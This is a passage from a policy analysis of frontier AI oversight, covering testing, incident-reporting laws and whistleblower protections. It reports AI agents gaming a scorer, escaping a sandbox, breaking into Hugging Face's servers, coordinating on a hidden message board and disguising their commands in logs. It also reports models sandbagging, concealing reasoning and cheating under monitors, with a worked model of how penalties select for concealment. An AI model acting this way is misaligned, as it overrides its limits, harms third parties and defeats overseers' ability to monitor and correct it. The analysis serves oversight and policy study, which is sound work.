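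A tester can look for the difference in the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, but this evidence is getting weaker too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on the institute's pre-release tests, found that several of the properties that let people monitor a model are declining. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are declining faster than they had expected.

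凤凰网 reports that, without writing down any steps, earlier models could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved some that would take about 40. A clean written record proves less when a model can work out more without writing it down. The institute also found that recent models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when instructed to, but it gave no figure for how often they do this in ordinary use.

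OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports a similar conclusion. Better basic training made models better at reasoning silently, and later training stages could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Because a government and a company with different interests found the same trend, it is hard to dismiss as an artefact of one laboratory's methods.

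Some older evidence is more reassuring. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that by December 2025 the British institute had found that models could sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. The ability alone is therefore limited evidence that models will sandbag unprompted. However, evaluation awareness makes this finding less secure, since a model that sandbagged well would leave little evidence.

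### Whether weak tests are worth keeping

Critics of testing can make a serious argument from these results. In the earlier example, a check catches 40% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If misaligned models recognise the test three times out of four and behave well whenever they do, the check catches only 10% of them. This is the same rate at which it flags safe models, so a pass or a failure gives no information about whether a model is misaligned. The net value falls from $0.76 billion to $0.01 billion, and the break-even probability rises from 1.2% to 4.8%.

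Even this estimate leaves out the extra freedom that developers may give a model after it passes. If that freedom adds $5 billion to the damage from each missed problem, the expected loss grows by 0.05 × 0.9 × $5 billion, or about $0.2 billion, and the test does more harm than good. A country that gives up a month of its lead for such a test makes a bad trade, even if misalignment is the main danger.

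However, the argument depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. Behavioural tests produce transcripts as well as scores, and if investigators read the transcripts and dismiss the innocent cases, they might wrongly flag only 1% of safe models. A failure would then raise the chance that a model is misaligned from 5% to about 34%, even though the test still catches only one misaligned model in ten. A pass would lower it only slightly, to 4.6%. Since a failure is good reason for alarm even when the test is this weak, a government can sensibly keep such tests as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that a model is safe.

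Outside testers also find problems that developers have left in place. AISI reports that by December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, and had found a way round the protections of every system whose safeguards it tested. Its repeated tests also showed that safeguards were improving. The time its experts needed to find a general method of bypassing a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No single developer could have assembled that record, because it covers competitors' unreleased models.

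These results concern protection against misuse, so they matter less if misalignment is the main danger. AISI's findings on cheating are more relevant. It built a monitor to detect models that cheated during its evaluations, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. In one cyber test that a configuration error had made unsolvable, a model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert at AISI, though it did no damage. Nobody had designed the test to look for that behaviour, and a developer might have found the same thing or discarded the run as faulty.

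The December report supports the case for outside testing. Governments know that models are becoming harder to monitor because the institute had access to successive models before release and tracked the same properties in each. If the tests stopped, models would continue to become harder to monitor, and fewer people would know. Even if the tests don't catch a particular misaligned model, tracking results over time can warn that a monitoring method is failing while there may still be time to develop another.

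There is no good estimate of what share of misaligned models a behavioural test catches. Researchers can train models to have a hidden aim and count how many their colleagues discover, but a model that acquired its aim by accident may hide it differently. The 40% and 10% used above are illustrations, and this section offers little evidence against a true figure near zero.

The loss in a misalignment scenario therefore depends on which testing disappears. Repealing EO 14409 alone would lose little directly, since the testing under it is for hacking ability. Ending the voluntary agreements would be a greater loss, because officials could use them to add tests of behaviour at short notice. The largest loss would come from cutting off the British institute, which already runs such tests, and this could happen without repealing any law. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether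 the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The United States also never required that someone other than the developer examine a frontier model's behaviour before release and have the authority to delay it, which is a second large loss.

### What faster drug reviews did

Drug regulation offers better evidence on hurried review than anything in AI. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return, the agency aims to decide most applications by a deadline. The deadlines were at first six months for priority drugs and twelve for the rest. Two studies from 2008 reached conclusions that both sides of the AI debate could cite.

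*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals bunched in the weeks just before the agency's deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

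Drugs with ambiguous trial results may both take longer to review and be riskier, so the deadline may not explain all of the safety problems. FDA staff also disputed the data in a letter to the journal. But a later and larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, as well as signs that deadlines cut short the agency's late deliberations.

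Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, compared the law's overall benefits and harms. They estimated that patients and companies gained $14 billion to $31 billion from earlier access to drugs, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each. Their extreme upper bound for the harm was 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that companies submitted under the law and that later left the market for safety reasons. Even the lowest estimate of the gain was two and a half times this upper bound.

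The two results are compatible. Withdrawals are rare, so a large relative increase can be a small absolute one. If 1% of drugs approved at other times were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 5% of drugs approved near a deadline were withdrawn. Most of the drugs approved near a deadline would still be safe, and patients would have had them sooner. A policy can therefore make individual decisions worse and still save lives on balance. Defenders of a fast AI release process believe something similar about that process.

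The comparison supports them less than it first appears to. Philipson and colleagues could set an upper limit on the harm because a bad drug injures patients one at a time and the FDA can take it off the market. A misaligned model that escaped might do harm with no such limit, and nobody could recall it. The drug gains also came from a law that paid for more reviewers, so they are evidence for faster review with more staff. They are weak evidence for a shorter review by the same staff, and no evidence for having no review. FDA reviewers also start with years of clinical trials, while AI testers start with a model that may be only weeks old. The model may well detect that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do.

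EO 14409's deadline is a riskier design than the FDA's. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug remains unapproved, but under the order the developer can share the model with its partners after 30 days, whether or not the government has finished its tests. The government therefore has a strong reason to begin with tests it can complete in a month, which are mostly tests of ability. Tests of how a model behaves over long tasks take longer, and they are the most likely to reveal a hidden aim.

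## Reporting incidents to government

Tests before release can find only what the testers think to look for in the time they have. A duty to report incidents deals with some of what they miss. When a model does something its developer did not expect, people outside the company learn from it only if the company tells them. With a reporting duty, officials can ask whether other models have the same fault, competing developers can check their own systems, and legislators can see which dangers are real.

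Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the case for a duty to report incidents is especially strong when a technology changes quickly and people disagree about it, because real incidents can settle disputes that arguments cannot. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say legislators may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. They see California's SB 53 mainly as a way to produce the evidence legislators lack. Waiting helps only if a government learns something in the meantime, and incident reports are one of the least burdensome ways to learn.

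Nuclear power, civil aviation, health care and the drug industry all have incident reporting systems, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out. AI developers have a partial substitute in an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities that bear on national security and public safety. Because the agreement is between companies, it gives governments no right to this information.

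### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define in the same way. The text of California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
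- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

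The first three categories require actual harm. A developer doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody gets hurt. It also doesn't have to report a model that escapes and runs on someone else's servers for a month without injuring anyone, unless the fourth category applies. Only the fourth covers warning signs without actual harm, so it matters most if misalignment is the main danger.

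| Law | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | State government |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief that one occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office |

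In California and Illinois, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The reporting period starts earlier in Illinois than in New York because the Illinois wording, which Levi and colleagues describe, requires only a reasonable belief, and a company can form one well before it makes the determination that New York requires.

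A California report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Under the rules reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Each year the office must publish an anonymised summary for the legislature and the governor. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

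### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, when only California's law was in force, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It ran many copies of them as agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. To see their full ability, it switched off the protections that normally block hacking and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain the agents. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

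| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving notes for one another on an internal file service, which becomes a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the open internet. Around this time an internal team notices the message board and the forbidden access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking tests and advise that the tests need not stop. |
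| 5 July | After the file service fails, staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of it. They take it offline and fix some flaws. |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. |
| 8–13 July | Agents build a new message board, reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
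| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI's staff to evidence that the intruders were their own agents. They tell Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. The agents also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

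Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request and published their analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The two organisations think the agents had already discovered how to produce the answers without solving the tasks as intended, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face's own investigators think the agents were looking for the solutions.

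The agents also tampered with records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, they disguised some of their commands, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. Other agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs at least three times before the break-in, but the company did not act on them in time. In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand what the message board meant, and OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

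### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three categories do not apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined each element of the fourth separately.

The first element is deception of the developer. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to cheat on its test, which may count as deception. But they may have used every available tool without trying to mislead anyone, and in July the public did not know whether they had hidden anything. The August findings on disguised commands make this element easier to satisfy. OpenAI could still argue that the agents meant to fool a scoring program, not the company's monitoring.

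The second element is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the text better. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on a contained task and, as far as outsiders know, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

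The third element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the break-in involved both. However, the risk must also be of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena consider an intrusion with limited financial harm far short of that threshold. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage, so a looser reading would be hard to limit.

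Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, and the state agreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. This was 16 days before the two reports appeared, so the state had formed its view without the published evidence of tampering. Arnold and Llerena particularly object that the law requires a company to report only once it knows that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has grown, when the report itself would help others find this out.

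European law might not have required a report of the incident either. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but only once they have placed the model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the research model behind most of the attack never reached the market. The duty might still apply because of GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe.

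The Act's definition of a serious incident is a second difficulty. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, that nothing public points to a serious violation of fundamental rights, and that "property" appears to mean physical objects. The European Commission has recognised that the definition suits AI products better than frontier models, and has tried to address this by including cybersecurity in its guidelines. The European duty still covers more than the American ones because it is not limited to deaths, injuries and deception.

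### Other incidents, known and unknown

Other developers made similar disclosures within weeks. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) collects the public record from February to September 2026 and codes 18 incidents. In four of these, Anthropic's Claude models reached real systems during hacking exercises after their instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four incidents. Meta also disclosed that its models had gained access to outside systems.

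Anthropic's explanation changed as well. On 30 July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, partly because the models' written reasoning described the exercises as simulations. In September it concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards that convenient conclusion. Outsiders who read only the July account would have been misled, and a one-off report filed within 15 days would have preserved the mistake. SB 53 allows developers to amend their reports but does not require them to.

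Only the UK AI Security Institute's figures include the total number of runs in which incidents could have occurred. In late July it ran 122 hacking evaluations with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' protections switched off. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. In one run, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. Some of the prompts contained errors, but agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. The 8% rate applies to hard hacking tasks without protections, and would probably be much lower in ordinary use.

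All the other figures depend on what companies noticed and chose to publish. Lemieux and Abouzeid say that their record cannot show how common such behaviour is, and OpenAI gives the same warning about its own disclosures. Using the record to compare companies is also misleading. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year. The first notices eight and publishes six, while the second notices three and publishes none. The first looks much more dangerous, although it has better monitoring and has been more honest.

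There is good evidence that the record is incomplete. A Reuters investigation, not OpenAI, made the May attack on a German website public. Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched the records of a public web-scanning service and found agents probing data providers, including a university library and an Australian government agency, for weaknesses. It saw the same pattern as early as March. CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 companies in a Stanford University group's study regularly produced incident reports. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

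### Objections to a reporting duty

Opponents of a legal duty can fairly say that voluntary disclosure worked in this case, because it told the public much more than the law would have required. OpenAI published its role one day after it found the connection, while California would have allowed it 15 days. It then released a 37-page report and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, from which they wrote 91 pages. A filing under SB 53 would have consisted of a date, a reason, a short statement and a note about internal use.

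However, OpenAI spoke only after Hugging Face, the victim, had announced the attack. Hugging Face was already investigating and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. How OpenAI handled the signs it saw when nobody outside knew about them is a better test of voluntary disclosure. It did not publish what its staff saw in late May, on 27 June or on 5 July until after the attack.

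A wider reporting duty, covering any loss of control, might have alerted the government before the agents entered Hugging Face. Under a 15-day deadline counted from 26 May, a report would have been due on 10 June, a month before they entered. Counted from the discovery on 5 July, it would have been due on 20 July, too late to help, but a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers. An official who received a short note about agents exchanging messages might have misjudged it, as OpenAI's own staff did. But a legal deadline also obliges someone at the company to decide whether an event is serious, and nobody at OpenAI made that decision in May.

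OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and repaired the failure. They studied the period from 7 to 13 July according to Forlini, or from 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local. Neither period includes May. OpenAI has not released the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how strongly it encouraged the behaviour. LawAI quotes Arnold's conclusion that voluntary reports have "proven insufficient" and his call for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate.

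State attorneys general do have such powers. Alabama's has sent OpenAI a subpoena, California's has announced an investigation, and 15 states have told the company to preserve documents. Officials can use these powers to get more information than any report would give them, but only after they learn that something happened.

The second objection is that reporting burdens developers. This is a weak objection to the present laws, because filing four short items costs a company with $500 million in revenue almost nothing and does not delay a release. A wider duty would be more of a burden. Models cheat on tasks constantly during training, and requiring a report each time would make the few important reports hard to find. A wider duty would also burden officials. If it produced 2,000 reports a year and each took two hours to read, the reading alone would occupy more than two full-time staff before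 anyone followed up a case.

Arnold and Llerena try to limit the burden of reporting on companies. Companies would have to report only the most severe incidents within days. For the rest, a company could send a brief notice first and a full account after it had dealt with the problem, or cover several incidents in one periodic report. It could also combine and anonymise routine cases. An agency could adjust the list of reportable events, so that companies could stop reporting a kind of failure once it was well understood.

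Someone worried mainly about China could object that a file describing how models escaped from American companies, and which defences failed, would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. A state emergency agency may not protect that file as well as the companies do, and confidentiality rules reduce the risk only if the agency's security is good. This is a reason to keep technical details out of the first notice and to store full reports with a federal body used to handling secrets. It is a weak reason to have no reports, because other developers, which may have the same weaknesses, would then learn nothing.

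The third objection is that penalties teach concealment. Companies can respond to a penalty by looking less hard. If a law requires a report only when a risk assessment finds a problem, and sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company can avoid reports by doing poor assessments. Models may respond in a similar way. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses what happens when a developer withholds a model's training reward each time a monitor catches it cheating. The model can cheat openly or conceal the cheating, and the penalty favours concealment when

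d_O − d_K > c

where d_O is the chance that the monitor catches open cheating, d_K is the chance that it catches concealed cheating, and c is the cost of concealment as a share of the reward.

Suppose that a model gets a reward of 1 for cheating undetected and 0 if the monitor catches it. The monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating. All cheating lowers the reward by 0.05, and concealment lowers it by another 0.1. On a task that nobody can solve honestly, the average reward is 1 − 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.15 for open cheating, 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55 for concealed cheating, and 0 for giving up. Training therefore moves the model towards concealment. The share of attempts that the monitor flags falls from 80% to 30%, although the model cheats as often as before. The monitor would have to catch more than 85% of concealed cheating to make giving up a better choice than concealment.

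If public embarrassment led companies to penalise every reported fault in training, a reporting duty could make models look safer without making them safer, and a government that counted incident reports would see this as an improvement. Hochberg's result comes from a simple mathematical model, and he notes that the July incident does not show that training had selected for concealment. But in an earlier experiment, a model penalised for cheating learned to stop revealing its intent but kept cheating.

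In Hochberg's model, an AI no longer benefits from concealing its cheating if the developer removes the reward for all cheating, for instance by repairing the flaw that the AI exploits. Rewarding the AI for honestly reporting that it cannot solve a task can also work, if the reward is large enough. Hochberg still wants developers to report each incident to an independent body, together with the change they made in response and an independent check of whether it worked. Such reports would be much more useful than California's short statement, since the repair may matter more than the incident.

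Companies have more reason to disclose incidents when the law fines them for failing to report rather than for the incidents themselves. American aviation regulators have long waived penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them promptly. SB 53 penalises the failure to report and not the incident, but its maximum fine of $1 million may be less than the cost of the lawsuits and subpoenas that a disclosure invites.

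### What preemption would lose

Preempting the current reporting rules would lose little information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the breakouts disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered California's law. Even if a company did file a report, it might change nothing, because the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A supporter of preemption can reasonably argue that a rule that didn't cover the most important incidents of its first year is not worth defending in its present form.

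The larger loss would be the chance to expand these laws. Their definition of an incident is too narrow, but they already require frontier developers to report to the government and specify who receives the reports and how they are kept confidential. A legislature can widen the definition with a short amendment. Arnold and Llerena would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody gets hurt, along with other unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would also extend the duty to models that a company uses only internally and let states share what they learn with the federal government. New York's law already gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the authority to write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but preemption could prevent the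 office from writing them.

Political support for a wider duty has grown. OpenAI's leaders opposed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after eight members of Congress called the dangers hypothetical. Since the summer, OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He has an interest in saying so, but SB 1047 also required yearly outside audits, and the auditors could have examined the questions that OpenAI kept from METR and Redwood.

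Preemption could improve reporting if a better federal duty replaced the state ones. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have overridden the states' reporting rules, but it would also have required a report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of any loss of control, with or without harm. That exchange would clearly improve reporting of such incidents. The federal government is also a better recipient for information about national security, and SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal duty in place of its own. Preemption would be harmful if it came with no replacement, or with one that copied the present definition and prevented the states from widening it.

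A gap of a few years would matter more now than later. Investigators could reconstruct what the agents of 2026 did because the agents left notes in plain language on a message board and discussed their tampering openly in their written reasoning. The UK institute expects models to become harder to monitor. If it is right, incidents from this period will be among the easiest to study, and a government that does not collect reports of them now may learn much less from later ones.

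## Protecting employees who report dangers

A company's incident report contains only what the company decides to disclose. Staff at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board in late May 2026, but the public learned of it only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

If misalignment is the main danger, the first signs will probably appear in training runs and internal tests that only employees see. Most other safeguards rely on the developer's account of what happens there. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in a 2024 letter, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), that without effective government oversight they were "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable". If rivalry is the main danger instead, employees have less to warn about, and a government worries more about what they might leak.

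Whistleblower laws forbid an employer to retaliate against workers who disclose wrongdoing or danger, for example by firing or demoting them.

### One disclosure under California law

If an OpenAI engineer had seen the message board in May and wanted to warn the authorities, the law might not have protected them. California's SB 53, the only state law then in force, protects only "covered employees" who warn of danger, meaning those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to LawAI, a court could read this to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. The law leaves out contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

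The engineer would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger met the law's threshold of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Notes between agents do not obviously give the engineer that cause.

She would have a better chance if she reported a breach of the law. All employees, covered or not, are protected when they report a violation of SB 53. A large developer violates that law if it ignores its published safety framework or makes materially misleading statements about the framework. If OpenAI had promised controls in its framework and the agents' behaviour showed they were missing, she could have reported that without estimating how many people might die.

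SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. It does not include reports to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. Nor does it explicitly protect someone who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. LawAI warns that a company could often work out who made a report, because few people may use the channel and the law does not explicitly forbid trying to identify them.

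If OpenAI fired the engineer for her report, she could sue, and the law would shift the burden of proof to the company. Lawyers disagree on what she could win. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists damages, a court order against the company and lawyers' fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the statute will lead to more litigation because it lacks compensatory and punitive damages. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

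Even a successful report might change nothing, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

### Dangerous but legal

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company can train a deceptive model without breaking any law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when a government employee reports it, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Federal laws for private companies cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. An AI employee can sometimes use the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, if the company violates securities law in marketing its technology to investors, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That does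 not help an employee who reports a dangerous model that the company has described honestly.

Some states go further. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* sets out a general law that protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. It also covers former employees and independent contractors. Workers must normally try to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, but they can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe the supervisor already knows and will not act.

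This general law makes a gap in New York's RAISE Act less serious. An earlier version of the Act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns, but the final law has no such section, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. Engineers in New York can still use Section 740, which sets a much lower threshold of danger than SB 53. California has no equivalent, because its general law protects only reports of lawbreaking.

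Illinois has both kinds of protection. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, largely follows California's wording on catastrophic danger, but it creates no right to sue and lists no fine for retaliation. An employee fired by a developer would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. That act covers any substantial and specific danger, and SB 315 extends it to reports that SB 315 itself has been violated.

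### The federal bill and the European channel

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees across the United States from retaliation for reporting dangers that are not illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It went to a Senate committee and was still there in June 2026, according to *S. 1792*, a page on the bill tracker Legisletter. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The draft Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals has become law.

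*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but finds several weaknesses. The most serious is that the bill protects a warning about danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond", a phrase that is new to federal whistleblower law and that the bill does not define. A company could cite almost any response as a defence. OpenAI, for example, could have called its staff's review of the June alert an appropriate response, and an employee who disagreed would have had to prove otherwise.

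The bill also leaves out people who test a model for an outside organisation without a paid contract with the model's developer. These testers may see the developer misreport their results to a regulator, but the developer can cut off their access and the bill would not protect them. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a developer gives access under a written agreement.

Confidentiality agreements are another problem. The federal bill would stop a company from enforcing one against an employee who had already made a protected disclosure, but not from asking employees to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, that such agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they can't be enforced. Illinois goes further by forbidding developers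 to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, and California has a similar ban.

The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025 for reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. The directive also covers contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and it protects public disclosure in some emergencies. However, it does not protect reports of dangers that breach no rule. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among those to whom protected reports can be made.

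| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and general law | Safety staff for dangers, all employees for breaches | Catastrophic danger, breaches of law | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | Lawsuit, court orders, lawyers' fees |
| New York, Section 740 (the RAISE Act adds nothing) | Current and former employees, contractors | Substantial and specific danger, breaches of law | Supervisors, then public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages in wilful cases |
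| Illinois, SB 315 and general law (SB 315 from January 2027) | Covered employees under SB 315, all employees under the general law | Substantial and specific danger, breaches of law | State agencies, federal authorities, managers | Lawsuit under the general law |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees, contractors | Danger without an appropriate response, breaches of federal law | Regulators, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
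| European Union | Workers, contractors, former staff, some relatives | Breaches of the AI Act | AI Office, national authorities | Varies by country |

### What happened to people who spoke

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but Sayidali and colleagues note that the law had offered him little protection. Kokotajlo then joined others in signing the 2024 letter "A Right to Warn". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for giving few details of the recklessness they alleged. The criticism was reasonable, although the signatories also said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

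Companies can still use shares to put pressure on employees. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only in sales that the company arranges, so the company can punish someone without firing them by excluding them from a sale. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to cover lost shares explicitly and to protect employees who need a work visa to stay in the country.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. The company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that studied the agents' behaviour.

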